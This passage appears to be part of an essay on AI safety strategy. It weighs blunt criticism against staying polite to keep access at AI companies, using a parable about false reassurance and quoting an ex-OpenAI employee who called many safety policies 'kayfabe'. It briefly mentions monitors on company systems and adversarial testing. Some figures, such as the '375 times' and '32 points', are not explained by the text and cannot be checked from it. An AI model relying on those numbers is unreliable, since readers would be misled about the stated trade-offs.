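Something like this may happen at AI companies. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, a former OpenAI employee wrote that many policies that safety advocates had promoted, including some of the commenter's own, were "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for a performance that everyone treats as real. The commenter thought such policies had some value as costly signals of good intentions but little direct effect on safety. The clearest exception was better security, which the commenter really wanted OpenAI to adopt.

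False reassurance can outweigh the benefit of advice to a hopeless project. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Amber, feeling reassured, stops looking for a better project that would have had a 15% chance of success. The expected loss is 0.15 percentage points, about 375 times what the tips add to Mr. Topaz's chance. If he had started at 15%, the tips would add 32 points and the same loss would hardly matter. False reassurance is therefore most serious for the projects where Coral says the help is least useful.

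Amber could reduce this danger by asking Mr. Topaz to let hired attackers try to rob a drone before and after he follows the advice. If they succeed just as easily the second time, she has no reason to feel better.

The usual reply to Coral is that people who insist on harsh truths lose their access, and that outsiders can do less. Amber warns Coral that she can get her access, but that Coral will lose it if she is rude. People with access can learn a lot, as METR did when it saw the examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. Outsiders also can't install a monitor on a company's internal systems.

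Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, though he thinks one more person matters less at Anthropic, which has many. People who do leave can speak more freely. One commenter counted about six who had openly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they quit.

How much candour is worth giving up for access also depends on the starting odds. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares loses almost no chance of success by being blunt and getting thrown out, and may warn other people in the process. If Greenblatt is right, the same bluntness could lower the chance of success by several percentage points, so someone who agrees with him has good reason to stay polite as long as the company is actually changing what it does.
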